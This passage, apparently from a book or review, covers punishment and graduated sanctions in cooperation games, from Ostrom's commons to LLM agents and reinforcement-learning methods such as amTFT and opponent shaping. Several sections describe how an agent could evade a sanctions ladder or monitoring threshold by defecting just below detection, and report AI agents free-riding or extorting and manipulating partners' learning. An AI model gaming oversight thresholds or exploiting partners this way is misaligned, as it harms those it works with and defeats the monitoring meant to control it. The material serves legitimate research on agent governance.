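The last two titles can both be true because one concerns individuals and the other groups. Within a group, a contributor who leaves the punishing to others will always earn more than one who pays to punish. This is the second-order problem again, and it can persist even when punishment by some members raises the group's overall earnings.

Dreber and colleagues' players also had less need of punishment because they played in pairs, where an ordinary defection in return harms only the original defector. In the first version of their game, a player who defects once gains 2 units. If the partner defects in the next round while the player returns to cooperation, the player loses 3, or an expected 2.25 given the 25% chance that the game ends first. Tit-for-tat therefore deters defection without a special penalty, and punishing costs a player 2 units more than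 defecting would. In a larger group, withholding contributions can't target the defector alone, so there is a reason to pay extra for punishment.

The time horizon explains much of the remaining conflict. Punishment harms groups mostly at the beginning and benefits them later. But the time needed for the benefits to appear can vary, and penalties may not decline once people get used to them. In the six-round game in *Justine Effect*, a study of punishment directed at unusually generous players, average contributions fell from 10.98 to 2.98 Czech crowns without punishment and rose from 11.06 to 12.38 with it, but the average number of penalty marks per player fell only from 1.72 to 1.61.

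Antisocial punishment remains a problem in longer games and larger groups. Many theoretical models had ruled it out by assuming that players can punish only defectors. *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff* describes how Rand and Nowak dropped this assumption and allowed every kind of punisher to compete. Punishment then no longer increased cooperation, and natural selection favoured substantial antisocial punishment under a wide range of conditions.

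A group can also use punishment to enforce a bad norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* tests the theory that punishment can sustain any norm, useful or not, through an experiment in which contributing was inefficient for the group. When members have different endowments or benefit differently from the pot, they also have to agree on what a fair contribution is. Reuben and Riedl (2009) found that people in such groups tacitly settle on a norm to enforce, even if it leads to large differences in payoff. So peer punishment enforces whatever the punishers expect of others, and it supports cooperation when that includes cooperating.

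### Ostrom's graduated sanctions

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for generations, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified features that the lasting arrangements had in common and the failed ones mostly lacked. One was graduated sanctions, penalties that start mild and become harsher for repeated or more serious violations.

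Many of these communities also addressed second-order free-riding by making enforcement easy or profitable for whoever did it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers could send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine. In the irrigation systems of eastern Spain, farmers took water in turn, so the farmer waiting for the next turn had a strong incentive to watch the farmer taking water.

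In the Japanese village of Hirano, guards patrolled the common land and normally demanded some cash or sake from anyone they caught there out of season. One year they found a group of villagers, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles before the official opening day. The villagers needed the poles at once to support their vegetables, and they thought the village headman had set the date too late. The village still enforced the rule, but asked only for a donation to the local school. For serious or repeated offences, villages like Hirano could cut off a household's access to the commons or even banish it.

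A first penalty this small can't outweigh the gain from a serious violation. Ostrom's explanation is that most members are willing to follow the rules as long as they believe most others do. A small fine shows the offender that someone is watching, and shows everyone else that they are not being taken advantage of. A large fine for someone who broke a rule in an emergency may instead make that person resentful and less willing to follow the rules afterwards.

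The cases don't isolate the effect of graduated penalties, because the same communities also had close monitoring, easy ways to settle disputes, and rules that the users had made themselves. Members may accept a mild penalty more readily under rules they chose. Robalo (2019), in *Institutional endogeneity and third-party punishment in social dilemmas*, tested this by letting some groups vote on whether an outsider should be able to punish them. People responded more strongly to punishment they had voted for, so milder penalties could produce the same cooperation. Overall efficiency did not differ between these groups and those where the experimenter had imposed the arrangement.

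### A ladder or a rare, heavy fine

The economist Gary Becker argued the opposite in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). The deterrence condition depends only on the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss. To deter a gain of 2 points, an inspector can check half of all actions and fine violators 4, or check one action in a hundred and fine them 200. The heavier fine deters equally well with a fiftieth of the inspections. Collecting a larger fine costs society little, since the money only changes hands, while inspections use up resources. By this reasoning, the best penalty is the largest one available.

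This argument holds only if the violator has enough points to cover the penalty. If an agent has only 50 points, the inspector has to check at least one action in 25. The argument also assumes that every penalty is deserved and every violation is equally bad. The case for graduated sanctions applies when these assumptions are false.

The monitoring program from the discussion of false alarms flags 90% of defections and 10% of cooperative actions. If the first flag brings the full penalty, an agent that always cooperates has a 65% chance of receiving it within ten actions. If the first two flags bring only warnings and the third brings the full penalty, that chance falls to 7%, while an agent that always defects still receives the penalty after three or four actions on average. Graduated sanctions thus reserve the full penalty for cases with better evidence.

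This leniency lets the constant defector gain almost 7 points before its third flag, at 2 points per defection, so the penalty has to take away at least that much. A more careful agent could defect until it is one flag short of the penalty and then stop. Old flags also have to expire, because otherwise an honest agent will collect its third after 30 actions on average. But expiry lets the careful agent start defecting again, much as an agent under review can make less effort once its score is safe. The designer can limit this by keeping the expiry date secret or by reducing each flag's weight gradually.

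Sanctions should also rise with the severity of the offence, so that an agent always has a reason not to do worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and George Stigler emphasised it in a 1970 reply to Becker. Suppose a small theft gains an agent 6 points and a large one 8, and the victim detects half of all thefts. If the fine is 10 for either, the small theft is worth 1 point on average and the large one 3, so the agent chooses the large one. If the fine for the small theft is only 4, that theft is worth 4 points and the large one still 3, so the agent chooses the small one. However, the lower fine deters fewer small thefts, since an agent that gains only 3 points from one would obey under the flat fine but now steals.

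A flat penalty also ignores differences in need. Suppose each extra hour of irrigation water harms the other farmers by 2 points. One farmer needs 2 extra hours to save a crop, and they are worth 8 points to her. Another would like 10 extra hours, worth 15 points to him. With certain detection and a flat fine of 10, she takes no extra water, while he takes his 10 hours and pays the fine. The community has a net loss of 5 points. If the fine equals the harm, she takes her 2 hours and pays 4, and he takes none because his fine would be 20. The community then has a net gain of 4 points.

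In *Graduated Punishment Is Efficient in Resource Management If People Are Heterogeneous* (2013), Yoh Iwasa and Joung-Hun Lee showed that fines that grow with the offence can maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs, according to *Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment* by Couto, Pacheco and Santos (2020). However, Iwasa and Lee's model assumed that punishing costs nothing and did not let different strategies compete over time.

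### Models and tests of graduated punishment

Couto and colleagues added costs and competition. In their model, players from a population of 100 meet in groups of four. Each has 1 unit and can contribute a tenth of it towards averting a disaster. If fewer than three contribute, everyone in the group risks losing what they have left. Some contributors also pay a tax to maintain an institution that fines free-riders. Players tend to copy others who earn more.

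The researchers compared fixed fines with fines that rise with the number of free-riders in the group. Under the graduated fines, a lone free-rider, who does not yet endanger the group's target, pays about half as much as each of three free-riders would. Graduated fines led more players to contribute but hardly increased the number who paid the tax that funded the fining institution. More players paid this tax when it was graduated too, so that they owed very little when there was nobody to fine. When the risk of disaster was low, groups met their target more than three times as often with graduated fines and taxes as with fixed ones.

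The result depends largely on the graduated tax, which assumes an institution that costs almost nothing when idle. Many real institutions cost money even then, as when a town pays its police in quiet years. Unlike the penalties in Ostrom's ladder, the model's fines depend on how many others are free-riding at the moment and ignore past offences. The model therefore supports penalties in proportion to the danger, but provides no evidence about escalation for repeat offenders.

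Graduated punishment does not produce the most cooperation in every model. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) simulated players who punish anyone whose contribution falls below their own threshold. When players interacted only with neighbours, strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment, possibly because neighbours who enforce a strict standard can form clusters and benefit from one another's contributions. The ranking reversed when players met partners at random. Real users of a shared resource usually have fixed neighbours, so the result for neighbours counts against treating Ostrom's graduated sanctions as a general rule.

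The closest test with people is van Klingeren and Buskens's *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Participants shared a resource and could sanction one another. Some groups used a strict scheme, while others used one that took account of a defector's history. The summary in collective-action.info's *Preventing overexploitation of common-pool resources with sanctioning* (2023) reports that graduated sanctioning worked better in the long term, but that there was only partial evidence for letting groups choose their own scheme. It makes sense that the advantage appears late, because penalties based on players' histories can't differ much until those histories build up.

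### Sanctions among language models and learning programs

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a choice that Özgür Gürerk and colleagues had given people in a 2006 experiment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could also spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The prompt did not give the models a goal.

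If everyone contributed everything, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, and if nobody contributed, 40. The table shows some of the averages.

| Player | Contribution | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006 experiment) | 18.3 | 1.66 | not comparable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 | 41.4 |
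| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did and almost always chose the group with sanctions, as most people eventually did. But every model rewarded more often than it punished, the opposite of what people did. The reasoning models cooperated less. In 69% of its decisions, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer, often justifying this by pointing out that free-riding maximised its own payoff.

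Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ask whether models that prefer rewards understand deterrence at all. Rewards are a weak incentive in this game. Contributing all 20 tokens to a group of seven costs a player 15.4, so the others would have to spend about 15 tokens on rewards to offset that cost, but only about 5 on punishment to make free-riding equally costly. But rewards move tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment destroys 4.

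Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the group's total, so o3-mini should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round from its contributions. It earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment must have destroyed the difference of more than 10 tokens per agent per round. GPT-4o contributed only slightly more, never punished, and earned the most of any model. The o3-mini figures come from a single run, and all the models date from early 2025 or before, but the results repeat a pattern from the experiments with people, in which punishment that doesn't raise contributions leaves a group worse off than free-riding would.

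Dasgupta and Musolesi studied software agents that learn to punish from experience. Five agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds. After each round, some could punish their own partner (direct punishment), an agent in another pair (third-party punishment), or both. Each agent had a public reputation that rose when it cooperated or punished a defector and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator. In some versions, agents could use these reputations to choose their partners.

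When an agent punished another, it lost 10 points and the target lost 3, a far worse ratio than people face in experiments. The punisher got some points back if the target had defected. When punishers got back 7 points, a net loss of 3, agents did not learn to punish and cooperation failed in every version. A good reputation and the partners it attracted weren't enough to solve the second-order problem. When punishers got back 12 points, a net gain of 2, cooperation emerged in every version.

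The form of punishment affected both cooperation and earnings. With direct punishment, agents at first punished cooperators so often that cooperation did not rise much until around episode 350. They eventually learned to punish only defectors, and rarely needed to. Third-party punishment produced cooperation sooner and at a slightly higher level, but agents never quite stopped punishing cooperators. Populations with both forms cooperated most but earned least, while those with only direct punishment earned most.

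This reversal occurs because, counting the reimbursement, punishing a defector lowers the population's total payoff by 1 point, while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 13. A designer who measured only the cooperation rate would have chosen the least profitable arrangement. In Törbel the offender's fine paid the official, but here the target loses only 3 points and the punisher gets back 12, so somebody outside the game would have to fund most of the punisher's profit. The next section explains how trained agents can adjust the strength of their response as they learn.

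### Agents that do not remember their penalties

Deterrence depends on the agent, or whoever designs it, taking the penalty into account. Many language-model agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent that received a warning yesterday may have no trace of it today, in which case it will repeat the behaviour however severe the next penalty is.

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) includes a ladder of sanctions in its proposed rules for communities of AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Sanctions progress from warnings to limits on how often an agent can act, then to the loss of privileges and finally to a ban, with serious violations counting for more. These steps deter agents that remember them or whose operators pay attention, and contain the rest. Because the system enforces every restriction, a rate limit reduces the damage an agent can do even if the agent doesn't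 know about it.

Sanctions meant to contain an agent should escalate differently from those meant to deter it. A warning has no effect on an agent that will not remember it, so each mild step at the beginning only gives the agent more time to do harm. Johnson partly compensates for this by letting agents and operators look up an agent's current standing, and by notifying the operator at the higher levels. The operator is often the only party that can learn from a penalty, so there is a good case for notifying it at the first step. The system could also include the warning in the agent's instructions at the start of each session, so that the agent would not need to remember it.

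The proposal treats broken agents separately. If an agent's errors look random, such as formatting mistakes or duplicate submissions, the system quarantines it by reducing the weight of its votes and putting its contributions in a low-priority queue. Quarantine doesn't move the agent up the ladder of sanctions, but the ordinary penalties apply if the operator fails to repair it in time. The system treats errors that consistently favour bad content over good as a sign of deliberate manipulation. The distinction follows Ostrom's reasoning about emergencies, though a hostile agent could try to make its errors look random.

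Nobody has yet shown that this ladder works. Johnson simulated 100 agents for 500 rounds, including malicious ones and ones that built up trust before exploiting it. In 30 runs of each of two scenarios, no agent accumulated enough violations within the 50-round window to receive even the first penalty, and switching the sanctions off changed none of the results. Either the thresholds were too lenient or the system had already reduced the influence of bad agents by giving less weight to votes from those with poor records. (The paper also reports that 3.3% of honest or malfunctioning agents received a second-level penalty or worse in the milder scenario. This contradicts the statement that nobody received any, and the same 3.3% appears with sanctions switched off, so the figure can't be a count of actual penalties.)

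## Learning systems that detect defection and scale their response

The responses described so far depend on an agent being able to recognise a defection. This is easy in a prisoner's dilemma, where the moves are labelled, and in a public goods game, where each contribution is a number. It is harder in most activities. In the Coin Game, which researchers often use to test learning programs, two agents move around a five-by-five grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The agents move one step at a time, and no single step is a defection. A step to the left may lead towards the agent's own coin, towards its partner's, or past both. Defection is a pattern of many steps, which an agent has to work out how to identify.

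An agent that detects defection by comparing each of its partner's steps with what a cooperative agent would have done can raise false alarms, because there are many ways to cooperate. If the partner's own coin lies two squares up and two to the right, the partner can go up first or right first and arrive at the same time. An agent that expected the other route would see a deviation even though nobody had lost anything. The agent therefore needs to estimate the consequences of an action, either for the partner or for itself.

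### Measuring what the partner gained

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to games of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose them, to earn more reward. When the researchers rewarded each agent in a pair for its own points, both learned to grab every coin. When they rewarded each agent for the pair's total points, both learned to take only coins of their own colour. The adapted tit-for-tat uses the cooperative policy as its standard of cooperation and the selfish one as its punishment.

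Their method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), switches between the two policies within a single game:

1. The agent begins with the cooperative policy.
2. Whenever its partner's action differs from the one the cooperative policy recommends, the agent simulates many continuations of the game. In half of them the partner takes its actual action, and in the other half it takes the recommended one. Both sides cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average score is its estimated gain from deviating.
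3. The agent adds up these gains and keeps cooperating as long as the total stays below a threshold.
4. Once the total crosses the threshold, the agent calculates how many rounds of the selfish policy would cost the partner more than it gained, with a safety margin. It plays selfishly for that long, clears the account and returns to cooperation.

This is the shortest punishment that deters defection, recalculated for each situation. Two routes to the same coin earn the partner the same score, so choosing one over the other adds nothing to its account.

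Lerer and Peysakhovich compared this agent with three others in the Coin Game. One of the three, an action-based grim trigger, defected forever once its partner took a step that departed from the cooperative policy.

| Strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score against a defector, relative to defecting | Partner's benefit from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
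| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Action-based grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The action-based agent was indistinguishable from a constant defector, because it soon detected a harmless deviation and defected from then on. Only amTFT made cooperation the better choice for its partner. Two copies of amTFT scored slightly less than two pure cooperators, possibly because one copy can mistake the other's punishment for a new defection.

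The researchers also let a selfish program learn from scratch against a fixed partner. It learned to grab every coin whether the partner always cooperated or always defected. When the partner was amTFT, the program learned to cooperate, and both sides earned more.

The method requires the agent to see its partner's actions, know what they are worth to the partner, and have an accurate simulator of the game. A constant defector also profits a little each time the agent returns to cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest increasing the safety margin after every punishment, which would amount to escalating sanctions.

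### Judging by one's own results

The same two researchers then dropped most of these requirements. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, describe an agent that looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold and otherwise plays selfishly. The threshold lies between what the agent would earn with a cooperator and what it would earn if it cooperated with a defector:

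threshold = (1 − s) × reward with a cooperator + s × reward with a defector,

where s is a small allowance for bad luck.

They tested this in a game in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but if an agent lets them swim across, they mature and are worth 3 to the other agent. An agent that finds few mature fish on its side has some evidence that its partner is catching them young. Agents using the rule avoided heavy losses to defectors and kept cooperating with cooperators. The rule resembles Green and Porter's trigger price, except that the agent resumes cooperation when its average reward recovers instead of after a fixed time. A partner can speed this up by giving the agent extra reward, which the researchers call "giving flowers to apologize".

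The allowance for bad luck also lets a careful partner cheat a little. With the running example's payoffs and s = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85 points a round. A partner that defects in 4% of rounds leaves the agent with an average of 2.88, so the partner can avoid punishment in the long run.

Rare but large losses are a more serious problem for the reward-based rule. In a version of the video game Pong where a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2, the rule did about as well as amTFT and needed far less computation. The researchers then changed the loss to 20 points with a probability of one in ten. The average loss was the same, but in games of 1,000 steps a partner now scored 5.7 points more by defecting against the reward-based agent than by cooperating with it. With amTFT, a partner still scored 2.5 points more by cooperating, because amTFT responds to the expected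 harm of an action before any harm occurs. But two amTFT agents playing each other lost 3.6 points each per game, compared with 0.2 for two reward-based agents.

Choosing between the two rules partly means choosing whether to judge intentions or outcomes. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, a person divides money by rolling one of two dice, one that usually splits the money equally and one that rarely does. An agent that judges by outcomes would treat someone who chose the die that usually splits the money equally, but had bad luck, as a defector. But people in experiments also weigh outcomes heavily, so an agent that ignores them entirely may not behave as its human partners expect.

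### Estimating a degree of cooperation

Both of these agents switch between full cooperation and full selfishness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, built one that can also cooperate partially. They trained a cooperative policy and a more selfish one, then blended them. At a cooperation degree of 0.7, the probability of each action is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on the cooperative policy and 30% on the more selfish one.

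To estimate a partner's degree of cooperation, the researchers trained a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps. They trained it only on examples from fully cooperative and fully selfish agents, but its estimates still rose almost linearly with the true degree when they tested it on policies that blended the two. The agent smooths these estimates over time and responds with a degree of cooperation slightly above its partner's estimated degree.

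The small addition lets two agents escape mutual defection. If both start at zero cooperation and always respond with 0.05 more than they observe, they gradually reach full cooperation, while a constant defector never receives more than 0.05. In the tests, pairs of agents that both started with selfish policies did reach full cooperation. But the addition must be larger than the amount by which agents underestimate each other's cooperation. If each underestimated its partner's cooperation by 0.1, an addition of 0.05 would be too small, and both would cooperate less and less.

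Wang and colleagues also tested the agent against partners that switched between cooperation and defection without warning. It earned more than an agent that always cooperated, and it and its partner together earned more than they would have with an always-defecting agent in its place. It did worse when its partner switched quickly. In one of the games, the network took the last 50 states as input, and each new estimate counted for 2% of the smoothed value. Even if the network detected a switch at once, the agent would need about 35 steps to move halfway towards the new estimate. Less smoothing would make the agent respond faster but also make it more likely to react to a random error.

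### Learning which actions do harm

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) connects a detector like these to peer punishment. The detector determines which actions count as defections, one formula sets the penalty's strength, and another sets the probability that the agent imposes it.

The detector is a neural network that learns by imagining the worst. Agent A gives it what A can observe and what everyone except B is doing, and the network assigns a probability to each action B could take. Training pushes it to maximise

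−(A's reward) + β × entropy.

The first term moves probability towards the actions of B that would hurt A most. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and its weight β stops the network from putting all the probability on a single action. The researchers don't have to define defection for each game. After training the network, they freeze it and train the agents' ordinary behaviour.

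If B has |A| possible actions and all are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/|A|. The method treats any action with a higher probability as a defection. Suppose there are five actions and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The cutoff is 0.2, so the first two are defections. The penalty's intensity is the action's probability divided by the highest probability, which is 1 for the first action and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the second. The other three actions receive no penalty.

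Penalties rose with the harm in both a public goods game and a hunting game. In the public goods game, which had four possible contributions, the penalty intensity was 1 for contributing nothing, 0.79 and 0.70 for two small contributions, and 0 for contributing everything. In the hunting game, it was 0.36 for ordinary selfish hunting, and 0.54 and 1 for two more harmful versions.

However, intensity is proportional to the network's probabilities, not to the harm itself. In a game with only one step, a network that optimised its goal perfectly would give each action a probability proportional to exp(−A's reward / β). With β = 1, an action that reduces A's reward by one point less than the worst action would receive an intensity of 0.37, whether the worst action takes away 2 points or 200. The worst available action always receives the full penalty, unless all the options are equally harmful.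 Intensities therefore rank B's options within one situation, but they can't be used to compare the severity of offences in different situations.

### When to stop punishing

The second adaptive part reduces spending on penalties that have no effect. The agent divides time into windows and records how often B defects in each. A window counts against punishment if B's rate of defection did not fall from the previous window, or if it stayed close to its earlier average. Windows in which B hardly defects never count against it, since there the threat may be what keeps B cooperative. The probability of punishing is then

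1 − (share of past windows in which punishment was ineffective).

Punishment is certain at first, and the first two windows count as effective by default. If B keeps defecting at the same rate, the probability of punishment then falls to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Tang and colleagues found this pattern in tests with fixed strategies, where their agent punished constant defectors often at first and less over time, and did not punish constant cooperators. When the partner was an ordinary learning program, punishment declined because the partner began to cooperate.

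Giving up on punishment saves money when a partner can't learn, but a partner that can learn might exploit this. In the public goods game described below, the researchers' penalty makes defection unprofitable only while the probability of punishment is above one in seven. A defector that kept defecting through seven reductions in that probability would bring it below one in seven and could then profit. The tests did not include a partner that planned this far ahead.

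### The condition for cooperation in a public goods game

Tang and colleagues work out how large the penalty has to be in a group of n = 5 players who each have e = 1 unit, where r = 3 multiplies the pot. A player who contributes gets back er/n = 0.6 and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others imposes a penalty F on anyone who does not contribute, contributing is better when

(n − 1)F > e − er/n, or 4F > 0.4,

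which means that F must exceed 0.1.

This assumes that all four always punish, and at full intensity. If only two did, F would have to exceed 0.2, and if only one did, it would have to exceed 0.4. In the simulations, a penalty of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested, up to 1.4 units. A penalty of 0.2 did so only when punishing cost 0.4 or less. The researchers attribute the failures at higher costs to weak deterrence combined with costs that made learning harder.

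The condition omits what an agent loses by punishing because these agents never decide whether to punish. The formulas impose the penalty automatically, and learning affects only the rest of the agent's behaviour. The design avoids second-order free-riding by assuming that everyone has installed the same punishing rule, although each owner would have a reason to switch it off.

### Four games and an ablation

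The researchers also tested the method in the Coin Game and three other games played on grids. In a snowdrift game with four agents, clearing a pile of snow gave everyone 6 points but took 4 from the agent that cleared it. In a stag hunt, also with four agents, catching a stag worth 10 shared points required at least two agents, while a single agent could catch a hare worth 1. In a foraging game with twelve agents, ordinary berries were worth 3 points. Some agents could also pick forbidden berries worth 4, but doing so permanently reduced the value of the ordinary ones to 1.

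The method did as well as or better than the alternatives in all four, and usually learned faster. Most of the alternatives were learning algorithms with punishment added as one more action the agents could choose, and few learned to use it well. Tang and colleagues also ran an ablation, disabling one component of their method at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the total reward all agents earned from the game.

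| Game | Full method | Untrained detector | Punishment probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

Nearly all the benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the trained detector with a random network and left punishment switched on, so that agents were penalized for arbitrary actions. In the Coin Game, the total fell to about what two agents would earn by taking every coin, which is close to zero because each coin brings 1 point and about half of them cost the other agent 2. In the stag hunt, the total was less than the value of a single hare, which suggests that the random penalties discouraged the agents from hunting. The comparison shows that punishment needs a good detector, but it doesn't separate the benefit of accurate punishment from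 the damage done by random punishment.

Fixing the probability of punishment at 1 made almost no difference, partly because agents trained together learned to stop defecting, so there was rarely anyone to punish. The measure also leaves out penalties and what agents lose by imposing them, which is the loss the adaptive probability is meant to reduce. The adaptive version had an advantage only in tests with partners that ignored punishment, where the fixed version kept punishing them and incurring that loss.

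Each result comes from five training runs with different random starting points. Similar results across the runs indicate that the outcome did not depend on a lucky start. But in each run all the agents used the same method, formulas and penalties. Such self-play can't show how the method would fare among agents from several developers, some of which might not punish, might retaliate when punished, or might find harmful actions that the frozen detector rates as harmless. The tests against other kinds of partner covered only the public goods game and the stag hunt. The researchers also set each penalty themselves, with the gain from defecting in mind. An agent in a market would have to estimate that gain, often from noisy observations.

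Another limitation is that the detector identifies any action that hurts its owner, which can include fair competition. A company that wins a customer by offering a better product, for example, hurts the company that loses the customer. This hardly matters in the four test games, where the actions that hurt the owner also make the group worse off. In other situations, the agent would need a way to tell which harms its partner is entitled to cause.

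### When both sides think they are being fair

Two agents can both try to be fair and still see each other as defectors. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two players, A and B, who want to attend the same concert. If both choose Bach, A gets 4 points and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

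An agent trained to maximise the total payoff would choose Bach, which gives 5. One trained to help whoever is worse off would choose Stravinsky. One trained to maximise the product of the two players' average payoffs would choose to toss a coin that both can see, which gives A an average of 3 and B an average of 1.5. All three rules treat the players impartially, but if A's developer chose the first and B's developer chose the second, the agents would go to different concerts every time and get nothing.

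Lerer and Peysakhovich assume away this problem by defining cooperation as whatever maximises the total payoff and assuming that any two cooperative policies are compatible. Stastny and colleagues tested what happens to amTFT when that assumption fails. They changed the Coin Game so that the players could collect some coins only together, and one player benefited more from these coins than the other. Always collecting them together maximised the total payoff, whereas a rule that also valued equality would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin for itself. An amTFT agent that defined cooperation as maximising the total payoff treated this as defection and punished it.

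The researchers scored each pairing from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best outcome under either rule. Two agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82, and two that both valued equality scored 0.95. When one agent maximised the total and the other valued equality, they scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped places. The swap presumably helped because the disadvantaged player then asked for no compensation, though its partner would have been willing to allow it. Different ideas of fairness therefore cause trouble when each agent's idea favours its own side, which one would expect it to do if the agent's owner had chosen the rule.

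As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose giving an agent a set of acceptable rules instead of one. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent first checks whether the behaviour fits another rule in the set. If it does, the agent picks a rule from the set again. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the rules. Two such agents scored 0.91. In the worst pairing, giving just one agent a set of rules raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent had the set.

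The drawback is that a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner's rule. Each owner therefore has some reason to build a stubborn agent, and if both do, cooperation fails again. There is also a limit to how well two unexploitable agents can do. If B's policy is part of an equilibrium in which both attend Stravinsky, A can't earn more than 2 against it. If A's policy is part of an equilibrium in which both attend Bach, B can't earn more than 1. When these two policies meet, A gets at most 2 and B at most 1, so neither does better than if they had agreed on either rule, and one does worse.

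A flexible agent also needs to know its partner's payoffs and to have the partner's rule in its set of rules. The researchers suggest that future agents might discuss which principle to follow, which would help with rules their developers had not foreseen. A partner could still present a self-serving rule as a principle, so an agent would need some limit on which rules it accepts.

### Shaping a partner that learns

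Another line of research, called opponent shaping, has no separate detector. The agent learns how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018. An ordinary learner changes its policy in whatever direction would raise its payoff if the partner stayed the same. LOLA adds a second term:

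change in policy = direct effect on own payoff + effect on the partner's next learning step × effect of that step on own payoff.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, if the agent answers defection with defection, its partner learns to cooperate more, which raises the agent's own payoff. The second term in LOLA's update therefore rewards reciprocity, and LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat without being programmed to use it. They can still disagree about fairness. When Stastny and colleagues paired LOLA agents from separate training runs, the agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but often failed to do so in the concert game, because different runs had settled on different concerts.

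An agent that can steer its partner's learning can also exploit that partner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that agents aware of their partners' learning extorted ordinary learners, but when two aware agents met, their attempts at extortion turned into cooperation. Cooperation emerged only if the training population included both aware agents and ordinary learners. Agents trained only with other aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection, apparently because they needed ordinary learners to discover that influencing a partner increases their own reward.

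Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary training of several models together pushed them towards greedy behaviour in every social dilemma it tested. To counter this, it used Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that adjusts an agent's learning according to how its actions and its partner's have benefited each of them. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) showed that shaping can also harm a partner. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaped partner earned 0.1 points a round, less than it would have earned from mutual defection.

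Early shaping methods needed access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule, which a competitor is unlikely to provide. Two studies from 2026 reduce this need. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, against a wide variety of partners. The models learned to adapt to each partner within a single game. This made them vulnerable to extortion, but they ended up cooperating because each could pressure the other in the same way.

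In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program discover its own learning rule by playing many long series of matches. Once trained, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. In a tournament with the running payoffs, it earned the highest average score, although six of its eight opponents outscored it head to head. Tit-for-tat similarly won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring its partners.

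The agent's behaviour depended heavily on its partner. With copies of itself, it cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% towards the end. Against an ordinary learner, it eventually cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. At those rates the agent earns about 4.4 points a round and the learner about 0.6, so the learner would do better by always defecting. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The agent therefore drew the learner into cooperating by changing its behaviour over the matches, not by its final policy alone.

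Lee and colleagues found no such influence in the Coin Game, where the actions have no labels. The discovered rule behaved like an ordinary learning algorithm there and came third out of five. They suspect the rule was too restricted for shaping, because in that game they allowed it only to scale an ordinary learning step up or down.

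## Reputation, reporting and false accusations

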